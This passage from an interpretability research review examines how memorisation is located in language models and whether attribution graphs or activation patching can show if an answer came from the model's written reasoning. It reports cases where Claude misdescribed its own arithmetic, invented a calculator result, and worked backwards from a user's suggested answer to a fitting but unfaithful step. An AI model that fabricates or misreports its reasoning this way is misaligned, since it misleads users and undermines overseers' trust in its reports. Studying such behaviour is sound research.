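Chang and colleagues also looked for passages that the models had memorised in ordinary training. For each passage, they switched off the 0.5% of neurons that the same method linked to it and measured how many of its tokens the model still predicted correctly. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 57.7 percentage points on that passage and by 14.7 points on other memorised passages. In GPT-2 XL, it fell by 57.1 and 4.8 points.

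Switching off the neurons for one passage often damaged recall of related passages. Doing this for one postal address made GPT-2 XL worse at other addresses, and there was similar overlap between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may be imprecise, but the model may also use the same neurons for related passages, in which case no method could completely isolate one of them. Switching off neurons across many layers erased a passage more effectively than switching off the same number in one layer. Layer 1 was the exception, but switching off neurons there also badly damaged other passages.

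Other studies point to different layers. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) links verbatim recall to short-range attention in a model's last layers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines a Qwen model trained with misleading rewards, such as random ones. It concludes that layers 18 to 20 determine whether the model retrieves a memorised answer, and that the later layers adapt to the result. *Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024) finds that where a model memorises wrong labels depends on the task, and suggests that differences in method and definition may explain why studies disagree. That seems likely, since looking up a building's city, deciding to give a stored answer and reproducing the exact next word of a poem are different operations.

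### A direction between reasoning and recall

Even if recall has no fixed location, it might produce a recognisable pattern of activity. In *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such a pattern in four families of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They compared questions that need reasoning, such as (5 + 2) × 3, with questions that need memory, such as the capital of the USA. For MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they had GPT-4o score each question from 0 (memory) to 1 (reasoning) and split the questions at 0.5.

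They recorded the residual stream at the last token of each question, just before the answer began, and averaged it separately for memory questions and reasoning questions. Subtracting the memory average from the reasoning average gave a direction, r. Cox and colleagues found a comparable direction between "no" and "yes".

The position of a question's activations along r correlated strongly with GPT-4o's score (0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B). Programming problems, which need both memory and reasoning, fell near the middle.

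Hong and colleagues then steered the models along r, towards reasoning for reasoning questions and towards memory for memory questions. They used separate validation questions to choose the steering strength. Llama 3 8B improved from 24.2% to 33.5% on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro, from 41.1% to 48.3% on the memory part, and from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K. Many of the other gains were only one or two percentage points.

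Pushing the models away from reasoning along the same direction reduced accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K questions, than on GSM8K itself. A small push slightly improved GSM8K scores. These results hint at contamination, with the models remembering some of the original answers. However, questions that are harder for a model may also be more sensitive to any disturbance.

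The main problem is that Hong and colleagues defined r by what a question seems to require, not by how the model answered it. They put all of GSM8K in the reasoning set, including any questions whose answers the models had memorised. A high reading may therefore show only that the question is a mathematics problem, even if the model is about to give a stored answer. Some questions from the reasoning sets did fall on the memory side, and they suspect the models answered these from memory, but they had no independent record of which answers the models had memorised. Lan and colleagues' matched pairs would be a fairer test, because the original question and its version with new numbers both look like mathematics.

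Training could also change the direction. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) starts from the premise that a single direction can separate the two kinds of question, and examines whether that direction stays the same after further training. If it changes, researchers would have to recalibrate any detector based on it for each version of a model.

### Removing the weights used for recitation

Merullo and colleagues studied the model's weights rather than its activity. They used the curvature of the model's error, which measures how sharply the error rises as the weights move away from their current values. For one memorised passage, the error tends to rise sharply in certain directions, because a small change in those directions stops the model from reproducing the exact text. These directions differ from passage to passage, so their curvature largely disappears when averaged over many texts,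 while directions that matter for many texts stay curved. The weights most involved in recitation should therefore have low average curvature.

To find them, the researchers ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo-2 7B, a model with open training data. For each MLP weight matrix W, they found the main directions vⱼ in which the incoming activity varied and the main directions uᵢ in which the gradients on the output side varied. Each pair of directions has a weight and an approximate curvature:

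weight = uᵢᵀWvⱼ

curvature = λᵢμⱼ

Here λᵢ measures the size of the gradients along uᵢ, and μⱼ measures the size of the activity along vⱼ. The researchers kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature, and set the weights of the others to zero. They did this in only three of the model's 32 layers.

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
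| Factual questions with a source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3% to 16% |

The 16% is for historical quotations, which the researchers hadn't used to choose the layers. An earlier method that learned which weights to remove from examples of memorised text left 60% of these quotations intact, so the curvature method seems to find something that different memorised texts have in common. It isn't perfectly selective, because the edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8.

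Removing the weights for recitation reduced accuracy much more on rare facts than on common ones. Accuracy on the chief executives of companies fell by 78%, while accuracy on the largest cities of countries hardly changed. A model may store common facts in weights that it uses for many texts, so those facts would remain after the removal.

### Why arithmetic looks like memory

Mathematics lost a larger share of its accuracy than factual recall did. In one GSM8K problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The original and edited models wrote the same correct steps, ending with "20 + 80 + 160 =". The original model then wrote 260 and the edited model wrote 220. The edit left the written reasoning intact but damaged the calculation the network had to do between two tokens.

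Merullo and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the edit removed memorised sums or the specialised directions they suspect arithmetic relies on. Such directions would have low average curvature because few other tasks use them, even if they carry out a precise, general method.

The simplest arithmetic test used two-digit addition and subtraction, and a model could have memorised all the answers. If the edit reduced accuracy on much longer sums by as much, it must have removed part of a method for calculating.

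A model that calculates an answer might still depend on stored facts, such as 7 × 6 = 42 when it works out 47 × 6. A detector that responds to any use of memory would flag the answer, 282, even if the model had never seen 47 × 6.

### Confining memorisation during training

Developers could avoid searching for memories by deciding in advance where the network will store them. Maini and colleagues did this with example-tied dropout. Some neurons are always active during training, while others switch on only for particular examples. The network can then use the always-active neurons for what examples have in common and the others for what is peculiar to each one.

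After training on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, they switched off the second group. The share of wrong labels the network reproduced fell from 99.3% to 3.1%. Its accuracy on the other training images fell from 99.9% to 90.8%, mostly because it no longer reproduced the labels of images that were unusual, ambiguous or already mislabelled in the original data. Its accuracy on new images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

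*Memorization Sinks* (2025) applies a similar idea to language models. Each text activates its own set of memorisation neurons, and must activate the same set every time it appears. This worked at several model sizes in small experiments with children's stories, but less well when the set often changed between repetitions of the same text. That could be a serious problem for test questions, which often appear online in different wordings. If developers assigned neurons by exact wording, each version would activate a different set, and the model might store the answer in its general neurons instead.

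If the method did work, switching off the memorisation neurons would directly test whether an answer was recalled. An answer that disappeared would have depended on those neurons, but one that remained might still have come from memory in the normal run, because the model could have calculated it once recall was unavailable. Researchers can't apply the test to a model trained in the usual way.

### Labelling a single answer

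Maini and colleagues used the number of neurons needed to change a prediction as a sign of memorisation, and identified individual mislabelled images with an AUC of 0.89. If the scores for the two kinds of image follow bell curves of equal width, the test can catch about 80% of the memorised images while wrongly flagging about 20% of the others. With 100 memorised images in every 1,000, it would flag 80 of them and 180 others, so fewer than a third of the flagged images would be memorised.

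Memorisation would probably be harder to isolate in a language model. The classifier could produce the wrong labels only by memorising them, but a language model's remembered answer to a test question is usually correct, and the model may also be able to calculate it. *Guess or Recall?* uses a language model's attention weights to sort passages into those the model has not memorised, those it can guess and those it recalls. But it studies verbatim passages in the Pythia family of older open models, not answers to questions.

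Curvature distinguishes memorised text from other text better for groups of examples than for single ones. In one layer of OLMo-2 7B, the half of the directions with the lowest curvature responded on average 23.1% more strongly to memorised text than to other text, but simple sums activated such directions too. A rule that classed an answer as recalled whenever the model could no longer give it after Merullo and colleagues' edit would probably flag a larger share of the mathematics answers than of the remembered facts. The edit reduced accuracy by 26% to 34% in mathematics but by only 14% to 26% on factual questions answered from memory.

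*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for image generators. It finds that curvature with respect to the input, instead of the weights, can show when a model as a whole has started to memorise. But the curvature at a single image doesn't reflect how many copies of that image were in the training data.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) distinguishes between information that a model has stored, information that is available to its current computation, and information that it uses in its answer. Even a perfect map of a model's memories therefore wouldn't show whether the model used a stored answer.

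Researchers could measure how often a detector mislabels an answer's source by training a model to memorise false answers. If the model had memorised that 47 × 6 is 283, an answer of 283 would almost certainly be recalled, while 282 would have to come from some other route. The test would be less informative about correct memorised answers, because they don't conflict with the model's own arithmetic as a planted error does.

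## Can internal tracing show which route produced an answer?

Researchers can also follow the computation behind one particular answer through the network, which is more direct than mapping a model's memories. They have done this fairly convincingly for single tokens in short texts, and in a few cases the result contradicted what the model had written. They can't yet do it for a long reasoning trace, and even a careful test can be misleading if the model has more than one route to an answer.

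### How researchers build an attribution graph

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps by which a model chose one output token. Anthropic published two companion papers on such graphs in March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. It has five steps:

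1. Train a second network to imitate the outputs of the model's MLPs using learned features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The network for Claude has 30 million features, with about 235 active at each token.
2. For one prompt, put these features in place of the MLPs. Fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on earlier ones, at their values in the original run. Wherever the features fail to match the original MLPs, add an error term to make up the difference.
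3. Choose an output token and work backwards from it, calculating how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the token.
4. Remove the parts that matter least, and group features with similar roles by hand.
5. Suppress or swap these groups in the original model, and check whether its output changes as the graph predicts.

The contribution in step 3 is a simple product:

contribution of feature s to feature t = a × w

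Here a is the activity of s, and w is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. If a is 2 and w is 0.3, s contributes 0.6 to t. All the contributions to a feature add up to its total input because step 2 fixes the attention patterns and the rescaling of the residual stream. Removing the least important parts of the graph typically leaves a tenth of the features and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

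The error terms make the substitute's output identical to the original's, so matching outputs are no evidence that the two models work the same way. Without error terms, the best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as that model on only half of the test prompts, which excluded tokens that were easy for the model to predict. Evidence that the two work the same way therefore has to come from step 5. Ameisen and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.72 between one feature's influence on another in the graph and the measured effect of removing the first feature on the second. The graphs predicted effects a few layers later reasonably well, but were much less accurate for effects many layers later.

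### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The graph for 36 + 59 contained separate paths. One estimated the size of the sum, combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a total near 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the sum ends in exactly 5. Together, these results give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6 of 36, Claude confidently answered 98. The answer was still the right size, but its last digit was that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the final 9 of 59 should have given 92, but Claude answered 91. The interventions are good evidence that size and last digit follow separate paths, though the description of each path isn't exact.

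Claude said it had carried digits, as in school, but the graph for its answer in that conversation contained the same features as before, so this account was wrong. Claude gave the account after it had answered, in reply to a second question. The example therefore shows that a model can misdescribe its own computation, but not that it would ignore a carried digit it had written down first. If Claude had begun by writing "6 + 9 = 15", later forward passes could have used the 15.

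The same features provide some evidence about recall. The feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 was active when Claude predicted the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. A stored answer to "36 + 59" wouldn't explain why the same feature works in a citation. Claude seems to have memorised the sums of single digits and to use them in a general method.

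### Three traces with the same digit

Another set of graphs deals directly with written reasoning. Claude had to multiply a number by 5 and round down, thinking step by step, and each graph shows why it wrote the digit 8 at a crucial point.

| Number to multiply by 5 | Answer the user suggested | Step in the trace | Main path in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| √0.64 | 4 | √0.64 = 0.8 | From 64 and "square root" to 8 |
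| cos(23423) | None | A calculator gives −0.8939 | No visible calculation |
| cos(23423) | 4 | cos(23423) ≈ 0.8 | From the suggested 4, divided by 5, to 0.8 |

In the first trace, Claude reports a calculation it really did. In the second, it makes up a result, which is clear even without the graph because Claude had no calculator. The graph also suggests that Claude guessed the digit, but this evidence is weaker because it rests on finding no sign of a calculation. Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may have done some computation they couldn't see, such as favouring digits that are common in cosines.

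The third case, in which Claude worked backwards from the user's answer, has the best support. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports that Claude originally gave 8 a 67% probability as the next token. The researchers suppressed each of five groups of features on the path in turn, and each time 3, 4 or 9 became the most likely token instead. When they changed the user's suggestion to 1, 2 or 3, Claude wrote a cosine that led to the suggested answer, such as 0.2 for a suggestion of 1. In the square-root problem, it kept to 0.8 and answered 4 whatever the user suggested, although it sometimes expressed doubt before answering.

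The cosine is about 0.755, so the right final answer is 3. Claude's 0.8 is correct to one decimal place, even though Claude got it by working backwards, so someone checking that step might find no error. Changing the suggestion reveals the problem without access to the network, but the researchers had to suspect the suggestion first. They acknowledge that they went into these cases with a clear guess about what they would find.

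The graphs also don't extend to the final answer. In the third case, Claude may have got 4 by multiplying the 0.8 it had written by 5, or it may have taken 4 directly from the user. If it multiplied, the answer would depend on the trace, even though Claude had written the trace to fit the answer. A graph for the digit 8 can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Parallel paths to one answer

Lindsey and colleagues found several paths to the answer in almost every prompt they examined. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, one path goes from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another goes directly from Dallas to Austin, which may be a memorised shortcut. Replacing the Texas features with those for California made Claude answer Sacramento, so the intermediate step mattered, but the shortcut was also active in the original run.

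In *How to think step-by-step* (2024), Dutta and colleagues reported that Llama-2 7B used parallel paths to produce answers when it reasoned in writing. Some paths drew the answer from the question, and others from the reasoning the model had written so far. The model was small and had not been trained with reinforcement learning to write long reasoning traces, so the balance between the two kinds of path may differ in current models.

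Attribution graphs avoid the problem that backup routes cause for ablation, because they estimate how much each path contributed while the model was running normally. In principle, someone could use these estimates to tell where an answer came from.

### From one token to a whole trace

In practice, the graphs often don't show which route produced an answer. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and even for these examples the graphs capture only a small part of what the model did.

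The most obvious obstacle is the length of reasoning traces. As of March 2025, the researchers had not applied the method to prompts longer than about a hundred tokens, and understanding one graph could take over an hour. At an hour per graph, explaining every token in a 1,000-token trace would take 1,000 hours, and someone would still have to work out how the graphs fit together.

Error terms are another problem because they have no inputs in the graph, so researchers can't follow a path back beyond them. In one example, Claude refused to write malware even though the user had scrambled the spelling of the request. Almost everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace how Claude had recognised the request as harmful.

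Fixed attention patterns may matter most for this question, since a model reads its trace through attention. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the graph showed that Claude took its answer from option B, but not how it had chosen that option. Similarly, if a trace ends with "the total is 282" and the model then answers 282, the graph will mostly show a connection between the number in the trace and the number in the answer. This is evidence that the model copied the number, but it doesn't show how the number got into the trace.

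Later methods remove some of these limits. Arora and colleagues trace the model's own neurons instead of learned features, which avoids the error terms, but they also hold the attention patterns fixed. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) builds a graph for each step of a written trace. Each graph ends at the tokens already in the text, so researchers still have to connect it with the graphs for earlier steps. Boppana and colleagues used probes partly because they consider the usual interpretability tools poorly suited to following information along a long text, but probes don't show how the model reached its answer.

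### Patching a step in the trace

Activation patching can follow information from one part of a text to another without a map of every feature. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) tested it on chains of two to six lookups. The prompt listed facts about invented words, so the model couldn't have memorised the answers. The model had to write down each step.

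For each step, the researchers changed one fact in the prompt so that the step, and therefore the final answer, would be different. They ran the model on the changed prompt and copied its activity at the written step into the original run. If the model was using that step, it should give the answer that followed from the changed fact. This is a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes at all, because the copied activity can disrupt the model and change its answer without carrying any relevant information.

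| Change made to Qwen3-4B's run | Gave the predicted new answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the written step, at layer 8 | 76.9% |
| Patch the same activity into a random position outside the step | 11.3% |
| Patch the fact in the prompt, then let the model write a new trace | 83% |
| Edit the step in the text | 88.2% |

The model clearly used most of the steps it wrote. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane also conclude that editing the text overstates how much a model relies on its trace, since editing changed more answers than patching did. But patching may understate that reliance, because a patch at layer 8 leaves the original word in the layers below, where later positions can still read it. By layer 20 of 36, patching had no effect because the model had already extracted the relevant information. The patches were also incomplete when the two words had different numbers of tokens.

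In the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, patching a step produced the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases with two lookups but only 29.7% with six. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane take this to mean that the weaker model's steps become decorative as problems get harder. However, the model had to complete the rest of the altered chain correctly to give the predicted answer, and it may simply have made more mistakes in longer chains. Text edits must also have become much less effective, since they scored only 9 to 19 points higher than patches throughout.

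*Bypassing the Rationale* seems to contradict the result for Qwen3-4B. It gives the same model a score of zero at every layer on a set of yes-or-no questions. The task was different, but the formula may also explain part of the gap:

score = (trace drop − control drop) / (trace drop + control drop)

The trace drop is how far the answer's log probability falls when researchers patch the trace's positions. The control drop is the same measure for random positions outside the trace. Negative scores count as zero. If both drops are 0.6, the score is zero, even though the trace mattered as much as the random positions. A low score at a later layer can also mean, according to the paper, that the model had already read the trace at an earlier layer. So a score of zero doesn't show that Qwen3-4B didn't use its written reasoning.

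The choice of tokens to patch also matters. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) traced the effect of a suggestion added to questions about whether someone had behaved badly. Patching the question together with minor tokens in the response, such as line breaks, recovered 16.2% of the effect in a small Gemma model and 19.3% in a distilled DeepSeek model, where the minor tokens included punctuation. Most of the effect must have involved something else, but these results suggest that parts of a trace that mean nothing to a reader can carry information the model uses.

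Some of a trace's effect may also have little to do with its content. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026), researchers copied activity from a run with a trace into a run without one, on 32 word problems. This moved the model's output closer to its output with a trace. Activity from a trace for an unrelated question had the same effect, though less strongly. Any patching test therefore needs an unrelated trace as a control.

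### A patching test on 47 × 6

Suppose a model has read the question 47 × 6, has written "40 × 6 = 240, 7 × 6 = 42, total" and is about to write 282. To find out whether that answer comes from the question or the trace, researchers could take activity from two other runs:

- In one run the question is 47 × 7. They copy the activity at the question tokens. If the model computes the answer directly from the question, it should now give 329.
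- In the other run the question is still 47 × 6, but the trace contains 250 instead of 240. They copy the activity at the trace tokens. If the model adds up the written numbers, it should now give 292.

The second run keeps the original question because activity at the trace tokens can also encode the question. If that activity came from a run on 47 × 7, a change in the answer might come from the question rather than the written numbers. Similarly, when researchers patch the question tokens, they have to hold the trace tokens at their original activity. Otherwise the new question could influence the answer through the trace tokens. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's prompt patch did not hold the trace fixed, since their model wrote a new one afterwards.

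The size of each effect is the rise in the probability of the predicted answer:

question shift = P(329 with the question patched) − P(329 originally)

trace shift = P(292 with the trace patched) − P(292 originally)

If 329 rises from 1% to 3% and 292 rises from 1% to 81%, the question shift is 2 percentage points and the trace shift is 80. A natural conclusion would be that the model's answer came from its trace.

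That conclusion has two problems. First, the trace repeats the 6 from the question, in "40 × 6" and "7 × 6", so the model might calculate the whole product from those copies. Patching the original question would then have no effect, even if the model never used 240 or 42. A trace that read only "240 + 42" would avoid this problem.

The other problem is harder to fix. As with edits to the text, the result shows only whether the model follows the question or the trace when they conflict:

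| Route in the original run | Route that wins a conflict | Answer with the question patched | Answer with the trace patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Trace | 282 | 292 |
| Internal computation | Trace | 282 | 292 |
| Trace | Internal computation | 329 | 282 |
| Internal computation | Internal computation | 329 | 282 |

The first two rows give identical results, and so do the last two. A model that normally reads its trace but has an internal backup can look as if it never uses the trace. Patching the question and the trace together doesn't help. Copying all the activity from a run on 47 × 7 recreates that run, so the answer will be 329 whichever route the model uses.

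### What would count as a decisive result

A decisive test has to measure what each route did while the routes agreed. Researchers would first have to find the attention heads that carried 240 and 42 to the answer's position in the original run, and the MLPs that added the two numbers. They would then replace what those heads carried from 240 with what they would have carried from 250. They would let the MLPs doing the addition respond but hold everything else at its original activity, so that no backup could take over.

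If the answer changed to 292, the trace was strong enough to determine the answer despite what the other routes contributed. The researchers would then change the route from the question in the same way. If that barely reduced the model's preference for 282, they could reasonably say that the answer came from the trace. If both changes substantially reduced that preference, both routes contributed, and it would be wrong to name only one.

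A negative result for the question would be informative only if the same change produced 329 when the model answered without a trace. Otherwise, the test may have missed the internal route. Activity from random positions and unrelated traces should not produce the predicted answers, and the pattern should hold for many other products.

This test still wouldn't separate internal computation from recall. Researchers would also need numbers too long to memorise, or evidence that the model reuses the same parts elsewhere, as Claude did in the citation. No patching study so far meets all these conditions. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane come closest, with predicted answers and random controls, but they didn't measure the direct route from the question or stop backup routes from responding.

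Even a decisive result would explain only the last addition, and 240 and 42 would each need their own test.
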